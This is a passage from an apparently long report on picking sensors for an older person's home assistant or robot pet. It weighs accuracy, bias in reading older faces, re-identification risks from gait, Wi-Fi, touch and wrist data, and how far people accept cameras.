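| Assistant does not wake | 0.5 | 180.5 | 181 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The detector classifies 190 of the 200 leans correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But half of all activations are false, more than nine a day, and each one might open the microphone during a private conversation.

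The ratio is worse for people who use the assistant less. If the woman meant only two of the 200 leans as signals to the assistant, there would be 1.9 true activations a day and 9.9 false ones. For only one in twenty activations to be false in the original example, the detector would have to accept about 0.26% of the unintended leans instead of 5%, while still catching 95% of the intended ones.

A second check is probably easier to build than a detector that good. The software could also check head direction, or run a video model on the 19 moments when the first detector fires. If the second check keeps 95% of the true activations and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 9 true and 1 false activation remain each day. This assumes that the detector and the second check make different mistakes. A woman who leans in to read a recipe on the display while stirring a pan might falsely trigger both.

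The senior-centre study has no figure to replace the 200, but a designer could get one for a particular kitchen by running the detector for several days with the waking function off and storing only a count. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also recommend judging systems by measures such as false alarms per day, and a family comparing products could ask for that number instead of an accuracy percentage.

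### Expression recognition on older faces

The best recent evidence on reading older faces comes from *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang from the radar researcher). The study tested five open-source models on FACES, a set of 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The models use the recognition programs QCS, POSTER++ and NLA, which their developers trained on two collections of internet photographs, AffectNet-7 and RAF-DB.

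| Program and training photographs | Errors, ages 19–31 | Errors, ages 39–55 | Errors, ages 69–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet-7 | 8.0% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| POSTER++, AffectNet-7 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 22.3% | 31.4% | 37.4% |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 25.7% | 32.7% | 39.3% |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 38.5% | 44.2% | 53.2% |

Every model was less accurate on older faces, scoring 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points lower for the oldest group than for the youngest. Some of this gap comes from the faces themselves. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, by 8.6 points, whatever the rater's age.

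The most important error for home use, which the averages hide, is misreading older people's neutral faces. The two models trained on AffectNet-7 recognised over 90% of young neutral faces but only about 30% of older ones, and they labelled 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry. People's accuracy fell by only 11 points between the same young and older faces. A camera in a living room will record neutral faces for most of the day, so an assistant using one of these models could repeatedly report distress to a daughter when her mother was watching television. The models trained on RAF-DB made different mistakes, mostly missing fear, disgust and anger. All five models recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

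The gap in accuracy between older and younger faces remained after Wang allowed for lighting, the strength of the expression and the way the software cropped the face, and using a larger model did not reduce it. She then retrained only the last layer of each model, which turns facial features into a label, on photographs of 36 older people. This brought accuracy on older faces to within about four points of accuracy on younger ones. The fix takes little retraining, but she tested it only on other photographs from the same studio set.

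Cropping also affected the results. Two of the models trained on RAF-DB stopped recognising happiness in young adults altogether when the software left a wider margin around the face, so a model can fail because of a setting that the family will never see. Three of the five models also gave less reliable confidence scores for older faces, so a designer could not simply set the software to give no reading when confidence was low.

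Earlier studies found bias in the same direction. Wang cites a 2021 test, also using FACES, in which four commercial systems were least accurate on older adults, and *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) cites another study that found elderly faces the hardest. But there is little research on this group. According to Wang, the latest systematic review, *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025), found only 31 relevant studies in almost ten years, and only six of them examined how age affects performance.

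All these figures are probably optimistic for a home. The people in FACES faced the camera under even studio light and made an expression on request. Without those conditions, the walking-guidance robot described earlier produced no usable readings.

### Does a face show what a person feels?

A facial movement is weak evidence of an emotion, and better software would not change that. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But it also found that the way people express an emotion varies widely with the person, the culture and the situation, and that the same expression can accompany several emotions or none. Someone may scowl because she is angry or because she is trying to read small print.

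A FACES photograph labelled angry shows an actor or volunteer who was asked to look angry and may not have felt angry. The 78% accuracy on older faces therefore measures how well the model recognises posed expressions. It could be much less accurate at recognising what people feel.

Newer systems combine facial expression with posture, voice and surroundings, much as the senior-centre researchers used the preceding conversation to interpret a laugh. This should help in the small-print example, if the camera captures the page. It also means recording more of the person's life to guess her mood. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues still list cultural variation and a lack of data as open problems.

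A designer can avoid much of the objection by having the assistant respond to movements without inferring feelings from them. For example, it can treat a nod as a sign that an answer worked without judging whether the person is content. If the assistant needs to know how someone feels, it can ask, and the person can decline to answer.

### Do sensors without pictures protect privacy?

Researchers often describe sensors that record no ordinary pictures as private, sometimes in papers that use those sensors to identify people. *Beyond Gait* says that radar preserves privacy because it omits facial images, then shows that radar can tell 11 people apart. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) presents a way to recognise people from their joint positions even after they change clothes, and says that using only this data "satisfies privacy concerns".

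Nobody can use a radar trace to watch a resident undress or read a letter on her table, which is a serious advantage in a bathroom or bedroom. However, the data can still show who somebody is.

Joint positions are a good test case because the five-step process above produces them, and deleting the video afterwards is a common safeguard. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 40 people performing everyday and other actions. A program trained on joint positions from some camera views used limb lengths and style of movement to identify the person in 75.4% of clips from other views, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

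Carr and colleagues then altered the joint positions to hide identity. An attacker who knew about the alteration and retrained on the altered data still identified the person in 49.3% of clips. Action-recognition software that was retrained fell only from 89.1% to 83.9% accuracy, but software that was not retrained fell to 37%. The researchers conclude that their method "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". A designer could use it to make stored skeletons less revealing, but could not describe them as anonymous.

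*MultiGait* offers the fairest comparison between sensors, because 199 people walked past all eight kinds at once. Within a single recording session, the best software for each sensor identified the walker in more than 99% of walks from colour, depth, thermal, lidar (laser ranging) and Wi-Fi data, and in more than 80% from radar. Once software had extracted a person's outline, the type of camera made little difference to identification. A thermal camera hid people's faces, but software could still identify them by their walk.

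Wi-Fi raises an additional problem because an eavesdropper doesn't need to own the sensor. Since Wi-Fi 5, devices have been able to send the router regular, unencrypted reports on how its signal reaches them, which it uses to aim its transmissions. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) showed that anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record these reports without the network password, and used them to identify 161 people as they walked. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) cites work that used the same reports to recognise gestures and locate people. A household that chooses an assistant with no camera can therefore still be exposed in this way through its router.

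People can also be identified when they are still. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 154 people in a small room, mostly sitting, standing or lying still about a metre from the Wi-Fi equipment. The table lists its result with the others, along with a much weaker one from *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026).

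| Data | People | Conditions | Correct identifications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions | 40 | Short actions, new camera views | 75.4% | Carr and colleagues |
| Thermal (long-wave) | 199 | Walking in a laboratory, one session | Above 99% | Todt and colleagues, *MultiGait* |
| Radar | 199 | The same walks | Above 80% | Todt and colleagues, *MultiGait* |
| Radar | 11 | Walking, sitting, lying and changing position | 68% | Wang and colleagues |
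| Wi-Fi reports to the router | 161 | Walking in a laboratory, one session | 99.5% | Todt and colleagues, *BFId* |
| Wi-Fi signal changes | 154 | Mostly still, one room, six seconds of data | 78.9% | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi signal changes, cheap sensors | Scenes of 1 to 10 | Controlled and realistic rooms, several people at once | 39% to 56% | Custance and colleagues |

These numbers should be treated with some caution. The two studies by Todt's group recorded young adults with an average age of 23, who could walk unaided and had agreed not to wear loose clothes. Both studies used the same laboratory in the same month, so their results may not be independent. None of these experiments shows whether an older person would be easier or harder to recognise. A limp or walking stick could make her easier to recognise, but her gait could also vary so much from day to day that she becomes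 harder to recognise.

Time and place matter even more. In *MultiGait*, software trained on some sessions generalised poorly to another recorded weeks or months away. For radar, accuracy stayed below 10% even after the researchers adjusted the settings. Bhatia and colleagues tested a separate set of six people in several rooms, and accuracy fell to between 14% and 28% in a room the software had not trained on. In their main experiment, 62% of the mistakes confused a participant with the one numbered just before or after, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so the software may have been recognising something about the time of the recording as well as the body. Their system was also only moderately good at detecting strangers, so it could misidentify a visitor as somebody it had been trained to recognise.

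Physics World reports that Julian Todt, who co-led the Wi-Fi research, accepts that there are much simpler ways to track people, such as security cameras and video doorbells. Most older people are unlikely to be tracked by a burglar or curious neighbour with a trained Wi-Fi classifier.

A home assistant, however, has few of the problems that made the software fail in these tests. It stays in one room, has only a handful of people to tell apart, and can keep learning for years. If the woman lives alone, it hardly needs to identify her, because the account is already in her name. The sensor adds a record of what she does. Radar software that recognises sitting, standing and lying down can also show that she got up four times in the night, or that standing up takes her longer than it did last winter.

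The evidence that sensor data can reveal a person's health is less complete than the evidence that it can reveal their identity. *SoK* (2026), a review of motion data in extended reality, reports that researchers have inferred health information and cognitive characteristics from people's movements. Headsets track the head and hands far more closely than a wall-mounted sensor does, so those results may not carry over. Breathing is a more direct sign of health, and Bhatia and colleagues note that high-resolution radar can detect the tiny movements of breathing and heartbeat. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) warns that Wi-Fi data released for breathing or activity monitoring may also identify the person. Cameras are no safer for health information, since researchers are already studying facial expression as an early sign of low mood and cognitive decline.

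### Making the choice

To detect a deliberate lean towards one display, the strongest candidate is a depth camera aimed at the person's usual chair. It measures the movement directly, works in the dark and records no readable letters or labels. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that installers often confine depth cameras to zones such as a bed or doorway, and a chair could be another such zone. Once the device has calculated the lean, it should delete both the depth images and the joint positions, since joint positions alone can identify a person.

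If the person signals with a look, the designer will probably need a colour or near-infrared camera close to the face. The camera can be limited to tracking head direction unless trials with that person show this is too coarse. Radar makes more sense when the assistant only has to detect that somebody has come close, sat down or got up, or when the room should not have a camera. Wi-Fi sensing is hard to justify for reading cues. In *MultiGait* it identified walkers almost perfectly within a session, but was wrong more than half the time about how a new person was walking.

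It is best to leave out facial expression recognition for now. A family that wants it anyway should ask the maker for error rates on people over 70, including a separate rate for neutral faces, and then check how often the system labels the person sad on an ordinary afternoon.

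## Choosing a sensor for touch and pressure

A camera can show that a hand is resting on a robot pet, but it gives little idea of how hard the hand is pressing, and it shows nothing if a blanket covers both. Poor lighting, low resolution or a bad angle can also hide contact, as Burns, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Endowing a NAO Robot With Practical Social-Touch Perception*. To read touch, an assistant usually needs a sensor in the object the person touches.

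A touch sensor in a robot's fur records nothing about a visitor across the room or the letters on the table. Stroking the robot is also much better evidence that someone wants a response than leaning toward it. However, people touch things in characteristic ways, so a record of pressure can show who was touching the robot and may also show changes in that person's health.

### How robots sense touch

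The simplest touch sensor is a switch. NAO and Pepper, two humanoid robots common in research, have touch sensors at a few points on their bodies that register only "pressed" or "not pressed". PARO, the robot seal, has sensors in its head and flippers, and responds well to gentle touches and badly to forceful ones. According to *Affective Touch Gesture Recognition for a Furry Zoomorphic Machine* (Flagg and MacLean, 2013), PARO also repeats actions that led to stroking and avoids those that led to hitting. This requires PARO to keep some record of how its owner treats it.

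Pressure-sensitive fabric covers a larger area. Flagg and MacLean wrapped it around a lap-sized furry prototype that cost about $73 to make. Plastic mesh separates two sheets of fabric. When a hand presses the sheets together, current flows between them, and the voltages at the edges show where the hand is and how hard it is pressing. Mesh can block light touches, so Burns and colleagues used a layer of foam instead. Their sensor measures forces from 0 to 30 newtons, which is roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag.

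Conductive fur detects movement above the fabric. A weak current runs through metal threads among the hairs. A moving hand changes which threads touch, and this changes the electrical resistance. The fur helps distinguish a scratch from a firm stroke, since the two can involve similar pressure. When Flagg and MacLean left out the fur data, gesture recognition fell by four percentage points.

A robot with a hard shell can use contact microphones, which pick up vibrations through the plastic. *Detecting and Classifying Human Touches in a Social Robot Through Acoustic Sensing* (Alonso-Martín, Gamboa-Montero and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that registers a touch when the ratio of current loudness to average background noise passes a threshold, and treats the touch as over after half a second of quiet. One microphone can cover a whole solid part, such as the head. By comparison, one version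 of Huggable, a teddy-bear robot for children in hospital, had more than 1,000 force sensors.

Contact microphones have a privacy drawback that fabric sensors don't, because they might record speech. The fabric sensors in these studies took 40 to 54 readings a second, far too few to capture speech, while the contact microphone took 44,100, the same rate as a music CD. Alonso-Martín and colleagues say that voices affect the microphone little, but a family should still ask whether it can record conversations.

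Ordinary sound can reveal touch too. *Sound-Based Recognition of Touch Gestures and Emotions for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses the sound of people touching a robot to recognise the gesture and the emotion behind it. *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026) presents this approach as a solution for robots that lack full-body touch sensors. Burns and colleagues argue that inferring touch from audio works only in a very quiet, controlled place, and most kitchens don't meet those conditions.

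Robot arms can sense touch without added skin. Sensors in the joints measure each joint's position, speed and effort, so the robot can detect when someone shakes its hand or pushes its arm aside. But a skin would show more directly where on the arm the contact occurred. According to *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), sensing and interpreting social touch anywhere on a robot's body is still an open problem.

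### Chairs, beds, floors and wrists

Pressure pads in furniture can detect some of the same cues as a camera. When a woman leans forward in her chair, her weight moves off the backrest and towards the front of the seat. Pads in both places can detect this even if a table hides her hips from a camera. Like a camera that measures only the lean, the pads cannot show whether she is leaning towards the display or the kettle.

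A pad under a mattress registers when someone lies down, turns over or gets up, and a sensitive one can also pick up breathing and heartbeat. An assistant could use these readings to avoid speaking while the person is asleep. Vibration sensors on the floor detect footsteps and heavy falls, but they can also pick up a dropped saucepan.

Pressure-sensing floors used in research record far more detail than anything a household is likely to buy. The platform in *First International StepUP Competition for Biometric Footstep Recognition* (2026) is 3.6 by 1.2 metres and has about 173,000 sensors, or four per square centimetre. A bedside mat may have a single switch, which can show that somebody stood up but not how they placed their feet.

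*Shared Representation for 3D Pose Estimation, Action Classification, and Progress Prediction* (2026) describes insoles that cost about $50 each and have over 500 pressure sensors per foot. Researchers use them to estimate the wearer's 3D posture and recognise their actions. A system without a camera could therefore still produce joint positions, which can be used to identify people.

A wrist sensor detects gestures and restlessness wherever the wearer goes, even when her hand is under a blanket. Many watches also measure pulse, and some measure sweat and skin temperature, all more directly than an ordinary camera can. But a watch also collects data in the bathroom and at the doctor's surgery, whereas a robot pet senses only what happens when someone touches it.

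| Sensor | Cues it can serve | Why a camera may miss them | What else the data may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure fabric | Stroking, patting, squeezing, force | The hand hides the point of contact | Who is touching, changes in touch |
| Conductive fur | Light stroking, scratching | The fingers are inside the fur | Who is touching |
| Contact microphone | Taps, slaps, strokes on a hard shell | Brief contact, or contact out of view | Possibly speech |
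| Joint sensors in a robot | Handshakes, pushing, guiding | Force is barely visible | Arm length, height, who is moving the arm |
| Chair or bed pad | Leaning, getting up, restlessness | Tables and bedding block the view | Sleep, routine, sometimes breathing |
| Floor sensor | Approaching, walking, falling | Furniture hides the feet | Identity and changes in walking |
| Wrist sensor | Gestures, restlessness, pulse | The hand is covered or in another room | Identity, daily activities, tremor |

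### What people want from a robot they can touch

Research on older adults has covered how a robot pet should feel more than how it should respond to touch. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of animal-like companions in which older adults preferred familiar animals with soft fur and often found hard plastic cold. The robots could not speak, but participants often tried to talk to them. One told a robot it would not be much use "if you do not talk to me". This complicates the New Hampshire laboratory's finding of a preference for pet-like robots in memory care units, because a robot that talks is less like a real pet.

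Better evidence about responses comes from a study of HuggieBot, a robot built to hug people, but the 48 participants had an average age of 30. They liked quick responses and gentle squeezes. They preferred some variety, and found the robot mechanical when it always copied them, such as by answering a rub with a rub. They also disliked pressing a button to start a hug. A button gets in the way when the point of the exchange is affection, though it may be fine for asking about the weather. A pat on the head could wake a robot pet just as reliably, using only an on/off sensor.

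Touch sensors can also make a robot more pleasant to hold. Burns and colleagues put their foam sensors on one arm of a NAO robot and covered both arms with a koala suit. Participants rated the feel of the padded arm 8.0 out of 10, against 3.5 for the other arm. Their rating of how much they liked the robot's presence also rose from 6.9 to 7.9 after they touched it, although it had not responded to anything they did. So some of the benefit of touching a robot may not depend on what its sensors detect.

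### Does it help if the robot responds?

Howcroft and colleagues searched for robots that combined speech with touch for social or emotional purposes and found 11 implementations. Only three had touch sensors. One, a robot arm that stroked people's backs, used a force sensor to keep its own pressure steady. Another, Huggable, sent its readings to a hidden human operator who controlled the robot. The third, HuggieBot, was the only one that recognised people's gestures and chose a response by itself.

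Most of the review's evidence therefore concerns robots that touch people, and little of it concerns robots that respond to being touched. Four of the five studies that added touch to speech reported better impressions of the robot or a closer relationship with it. Two of the three that added speech to touch also found benefits. The sessions were mostly short and took place in laboratories.

These effects can vary between studies. In two Dutch studies, a NAO robot spoke soothing phrases during frightening films and put a hand on some participants' shoulders. The first study, with 39 adults, found no clear benefit from the touch. The second, with 67 adults, found lower heart rates and greater feelings of intimacy with touch. Participants in the second study had got used to the robot beforehand, which may explain the difference. That study was also the only one in the review to report an age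 range extending past 60. One team designed a wearable stuffed toy to support older adults on outings but tested it on 26 people aged 19 to 25.

The review excluded PARO because it does not speak, but Howcroft and colleagues cite other research that links robots responding to stroking or hugging with calm and greater engagement. In other work they cite, contact with LOVOT, a soft companion robot, was associated with lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Long-term LOVOT owners also had higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, but people who buy a cuddly robot and keep it for years may already have differed from other people.

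None of this shows how much the sensor contributes. In a hospital trial, children aged 3 to 10 showed more positive feelings and less sadness with Huggable than with a tablet character or an ordinary plush bear, but the robot also moved and talked, and a person was operating it. Flagg and MacLean report that another robot pet, the Haptic Creature, lowered signs of anxiety when people felt it "breathe", but a robot can breathe at a fixed pace without sensing anything.

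A fair test would give older people two identical robot pets, one that responds to touch and one that makes the same movements at random. Until a designer has run that test, it makes sense to try a soft, warm robot with little or no sensing first, just as it makes sense to try a button before a lean detector. If the person keeps stroking the robot and seems disappointed that nothing happens, that is a reason to add a sensor.

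### Recognising gestures and force

Software can recognise touch gestures fairly well when people perform them on request. Burns and colleagues asked 15 adults, with an average age of 32, to hit, poke, squeeze, stroke and tickle four parts of a NAO robot's arm, both gently and energetically. The software identified both the gesture and the force correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 9% by guessing. Energetic squeezing was easiest to recognise (88%) and gentle tickling hardest (64%). The software was 89.3% accurate at judging force alone, and it identified the part of the arm being touched at least 96% of the time.

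These results probably overstate how well the system would work with a new person. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, then randomly assigned the windows to training or testing. The software could therefore train on part of the same touch it was later tested on, and its training data included all 15 people. The researchers recruited participants through their own institute, and 11 of them had designed, built or programmed robots.

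In *Different Strokes and Different Folks* (2015), Cang, Bucci and colleagues tested pressure fabric in more lifelike conditions. Ten people touched the fabric on a table, with various padding beneath it and covers over it. Another 16 touched it on the CuddleBot, a cat-sized robot that appears to breathe. The software had to recognise six gestures and the absence of touch, so random guessing would have scored about 14%. Accuracy was 90.0% on the table and 82.1% on the robot. For the most realistic condition, with the robot moving under thick fur, the paper gives 79.4% in one place and 88.6% in another.

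The software that produced these figures also had an advantage, because its input included a label identifying which participant was touching the robot. A robot pet at home would have to identify the person first or predict the gesture without that information.

Accuracy often improves when software learns from only one person. Flagg and MacLean achieved 86% accuracy with a single model for 16 people, and an average of 94% with a separate model for each. One person may call a touch a "rub" that another would call a "scratch", so the software has fewer interpretations to learn if only one person uses the robot.

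Alonso-Martín and colleagues report an F-score (F1), which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. For strokes, precision is the share of touches labelled "stroke" that were strokes, and recall is the share of real strokes that the software found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, F1 is 0.72, slightly below their average of 0.75, because F1 is lower when the two differ. A perfect score is 1. The contact microphones had an average F1 of 0.81 across four gestures (strokes, taps, slaps and tickles) from 25 people.

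Nearly everyone in these experiments touched a stationary robot in front of them because a researcher had asked them to. At home, the robot's sensors would also respond when someone carried it under one arm, a cat slept against it or a cushion fell on it. Flagg and MacLean warn that people may touch a robot very differently once they can carry it around. The software also has to detect when one gesture ends and the next begins, which the researchers did for it in most of these tests.

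### From a gesture to a feeling

Recognising that someone is stroking an object is much easier than working out what they feel. In *Recognizing affect in human touch of a robot* (2014), Altun and MacLean asked participants to imagine nine emotions and express each by touching a lap-sized robot pet fitted with pressure sensors and an accelerometer. A single model for all participants identified the intended emotion 36% of the time, and separate models for each person averaged 48%, compared with 11% for guessing.

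So touch carries some information about emotion, but even the personal models were wrong more than half the time. The participants were also trying to communicate, whereas someone who strokes a robot while watching television may not be expressing anything.

People also find it difficult to recognise emotions from touch. *Touch Speaks, Sound Feels* (2025) cites an experiment in which people recognised emotions such as anger, fear, love and sympathy from another person's touch alone 48% to 83% of the time. They did worse with embarrassment, envy and pride. The paper also cites research that identified 23 kinds of touch, including hugging, squeezing and shaking, that did not each correspond to a single emotion. A tight squeeze might mean affection or fear, and the person receiving it would normally use the rest of the conversation to tell which.

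A robot pet can avoid this guess by responding only to the touch itself, as an assistant can with a nod. It can lean into a gentle stroke and pull back from a hard one, whatever the person's reason for the touch.

### Touch can identify the person

The differences between people that make personal models more accurate also make people recognisable. Flagg and MacLean used their data to identify which of the 16 participants was touching the prototype, and the software was right 79% of the time. When it used only the tickling data, it was right 95% of the time, because people tickled in very different ways.

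Cang and colleagues' software also identified who was touching the sensor, with 78.5% accuracy among the 10 people at the table and 80.3% among the 16 who touched the robot. Accuracy rose to 89.8% when the researchers trained and tested the software only on the moving, fur-covered robot, so thick fur did not hide identity. Keeping a hand still on the robot was one of the most revealing gestures, perhaps because some people's hands rest more heavily than others'.

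Software can also identify people from the readings of a robot's joints. In *Hand-in-Hand* (2023), Saad, Pascher and colleagues asked 18 people aged 22 to 55 to trace four letters with a robot arm and to shake its artificial hand in two ways. The software identified them with an F1 score of 0.87.

Recognising people from even the first reading of each movement gave an F1 of 0.58. The researchers think this is because height and arm length affect where a person begins. They also point out that existing robot arms could gain this ability without new hardware. A family might therefore buy a robot that cannot recognise people and later receive a software update that enables it.

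Six of the participants came back nine months later. When the researchers trained the software on one session and tested it on the other, F1 fell sharply to 0.54, which is still well above chance for six people. Saad and colleagues suggest that participants' bodies had changed slightly and that their movements were inconsistent because the task was unfamiliar. They conclude that such a system needs continuous retraining. Such changes would make an old, leaked recording less useful to a stranger, but a robot pet that someone strokes every day could keep its model of her up to date.

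Larger studies have used touchscreens, which smart displays also have. In *Touch and You're Trapp(ck)ed* (2018), Masood, Zhao and colleagues collected swipes, taps, keystrokes and handwriting from 89 users, and correctly re-identified returning users more than 90% of the time. *Fingerprinting and personal information leakage from touchscreen interactions* (2022) reports accuracies of up to 74% for matching a new session to its user, up to 66% for predicting age group and up to 62% for predicting gender. The age and gender predictions are weak evidence about any one person. The paper also notes that mobile apps can collect these data without asking for extra permission.

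Touch reflects a person's body as well as her habits. *BioMoTouch* (2026) cites research that used finger shape to tell people apart. Physical traits such as hand size are harder to change than habits such as how a person swipes.

Footsteps are a harder case because people change their shoes. For the StepUP competitions, participants walked barefoot or in socks, in standard trainers and in two pairs of their own shoes, at four speeds. *On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness* (2026) uses recordings of this kind to study whether software can recognise people in footwear that is new to it. According to *The 2nd International StepUP Competition for Biometric Footstep Recognition* (2026), participants agreed to the release of their "de-identified" recordings in a public repository. Even without names, these recordings still contain the patterns that the competitors were trying to recognise.

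### Re-identification from the wrist

The largest of these studies used wrist sensors. In *WristPrint* (2021), Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues analysed ten weeks of movement data from 353 employees with an average age of 31.7. They estimated the risk that an attacker who had a sample of someone's wrist movements and knew their name could find them in a database without names. With a full day of data, this re-identification risk averaged 96%.

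The 96% figure covers both matching people who are in the database and correctly recognising that others are not, so it isn't the share of people the attacker would find. With an hour of data, the software matched 94% of the people in the database and wrongly matched at most 1.75% of those who weren't.

People were easiest to identify while exercising and hardest to identify while sitting or standing still. Someone who spends most of the day in a chair might therefore be harder to recognise, but the study did not include retired people. The training and test data also came from the same ten weeks, so the study does not show how well people could be identified from the same training data years later.

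*Slice it up* (2023), by Lange, Christen and colleagues, describes an attack that identifies people from smartwatch data and needs no training data. It stretches and compresses two recordings in time to find the best alignment, then measures how much they differ. Short segments of data on movement, pulse, sweat and skin temperature were enough to identify all 15 people in one dataset. However, the researchers cut the attacker's sample from the same 36-minute recordings they were trying to match, which is much easier than matching data from different days. Adding random noise greatly reduced the risk of identification and made the data only moderately less useful for detecting stress.

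| Data | People | Time between training or sample data and test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches on a furry prototype | 16 | Same session | 79% correct | Flagg and MacLean |
| Touches on a moving, furry robot | 16 | Same session | 89.8% correct | Cang and colleagues |
| Movements of a robot arm | 18 | Same session | F1 of 0.87 | Saad and colleagues |
| Movements of a robot arm | 6 | Nine months | F1 of 0.54 | Saad and colleagues |
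| Touchscreen gestures | 89 | Returning users | Over 90% correct | Masood and colleagues |
| Wrist movements, one day | 353 | Within ten weeks | 96% average risk | Saleheen and colleagues |
| Smartwatch signals | 15 | Same recording | Up to 100% correct | Lange and colleagues |

The robot studies with the highest percentages had 10 to 18 participants each, and where the researchers reported ages, most participants were young. Nobody in the robot-arm study reported an injury or limited movement, so it is unclear, as with walking, whether arthritis or a tremor would make someone easier or harder to recognise.

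### Tremor, grip and gait

Identifying someone from sensor data matters more if the data also reveal illness. Saleheen and colleagues cite research that used wrist sensors to detect tremor, pain, smoking and everyday activities such as eating and brushing teeth. They also cite work that inferred age, gender, race and type of job from movement data.

*WristPrint* also describes how re-identification could expose a health condition that the original data do not show. Suppose a woman once took part in a study of tremor, and the researchers published her wrist data without her name. Years later, she lets an insurer collect data from her watch in return for a discount. If the insurer can match the two recordings, it learns about the tremor without her disclosing it. The recordings would have to match despite being made years apart, which *WristPrint* did not test.

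A robot pet might detect some signs of illness directly. A Parkinson's tremor at rest typically has about four to six cycles a second. A sensor needs at least two readings per cycle to register a vibration, so the fabric sensors, with 40 or more readings a second, are fast enough. But they may not be able to distinguish a tremor from tickling, or detect it through thick fur. None of the robot-touch experiments described here involved diagnosis.

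Weak grip and slow walking are common signs of frailty, but some sensors could measure them better than others. The foam sensor on the NAO robot measures only up to 30 newtons, far below the full grip of most adults, so it could not replace a clinical grip test. It might still show that someone squeezes the robot's hand less firmly than they did last year. A floor with densely spaced pressure sensors could record a shorter step or a dragging foot, while a bedside mat with one switch could show only how often someone gets up.

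Cang and colleagues suggest that a robot could store a person's usual "touch signature" and use departures from it to infer her emotional state. The same comparison might also detect the effects of a stroke, a sore wrist or a new medicine, and the robot could easily misclassify these as sadness. Some people would welcome a robot that detected such changes, but others who bought it to have something to pet might not want it to monitor them for illness.

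### How much detail does the robot need?

For a robot pet, a few large pressure sensors that distinguish gentle from forceful touch are probably enough. Burns and colleagues based their design partly on interviews with 11 autism specialists. The specialists wanted a robot for children to sense both light and forceful touch over a large area, but it only needed to identify which general part of its body was touched. The researchers think these needs are similar for most people. Each of their sensors covers one segment of the arm and does not record where on that segment the touch occurs.

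Leaving out the exact position of a touch may also protect privacy. Cang and colleagues found that changes in pressure helped most in recognising the gesture, while changes in location helped most in recognising the person. A sensor that measures only pressure could therefore lose more information about identity than about the gesture. Its data would still not be anonymous, because pressure can show whether someone has a heavy or light hand.

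Personal models can improve recognition, but the robot has to keep a description of how its owner touches it, which could also be used to identify her. They are worth considering if a standard model keeps misreading the touch of someone with stiff or shaky hands. For most other owners, the robot can respond to each touch and then delete the reading.

A chair pad is a reasonable alternative to a depth camera if the person always sits in the same place and does not want a camera, but it will need a second signal, such as a spoken request, to limit false activations. A wrist sensor is harder to justify for conversation alone, because it records the whole day to catch a few gestures. If the person already wears one for health reasons, it could send the assistant a single signal, such as a raised hand, without the underlying movement data.

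## Finding out which sensors the person will accept, and where

Even the technically best sensor is suitable only if the person who has to live with it accepts it. A depth camera pointed at her usual chair may be the best way to detect a lean, but it is useless if she hangs a cloth over it. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance* (Tham, Brady and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which older people living with cameras blocked the lenses, hid behind furniture and walked backwards so that the software could not detect their faces.

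Most research on this question is about cameras that detect falls or monitor health. An assistant that notices when someone leans toward it offers a smaller benefit, since it mainly saves the person from having to say "Alexa". It also might never show a picture to anyone, which could make it easier to accept. The results below are therefore only a rough guide to whether people would accept a camera that makes conversation easier.

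### Fifty studies of cameras at home

Tham and colleagues searched up to June 2024 for studies of people aged 60 and over living in private homes. They kept 50 of almost 4,000 records. More than half of the studies were purely qualitative, and the samples ranged from 5 to 756 people. The cameras in the studies were fixed in a room or built into a robot, and software analysed what they recorded.

The reviewers marked each passage that gave a reason for rejecting a camera (a barrier) or accepting one (a facilitator). They sorted these passages using the Theoretical Domains Framework, which divides influences on behaviour into 14 domains, and grouped similar passages within each domain. This produced 28 barriers and 19 facilitators, which they ranked by how often each occurred.

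Tham and colleagues identified privacy and data protection as the main barrier. It belongs to the largest domain, "beliefs about consequences", which accounts for 336 of the 993 coded passages (34%). That domain also includes false alarms and whether people found the camera useful, so privacy accounts for only part of the 34%. The count also depends on what researchers asked. If they question every participant about privacy, they will collect many passages about it, even if it changes nobody's decision. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that frequency is only a stand-in for importance, and they did not assess the quality of the studies.

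Other barriers included cost, false alarms, stigma and the feeling that cameras were for somebody frailer. People were more willing to accept a camera if they found it useful or felt they needed care. They generally preferred cameras in living rooms and kitchens to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, but some wanted one in the bathroom because they were afraid of falling there. A few thought a home with cameras would give them more privacy than a care home, where other residents come and go.

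Some participants wanted cameras to be as invisible as possible, and the reviewers recommend hiding or shrinking them to reduce stigma. This is risky advice for an assistant, because visitors cannot object to a camera they haven't noticed, and the owner may forget to turn it off. A small camera with a visible shutter would be a better compromise.

### What the camera would film

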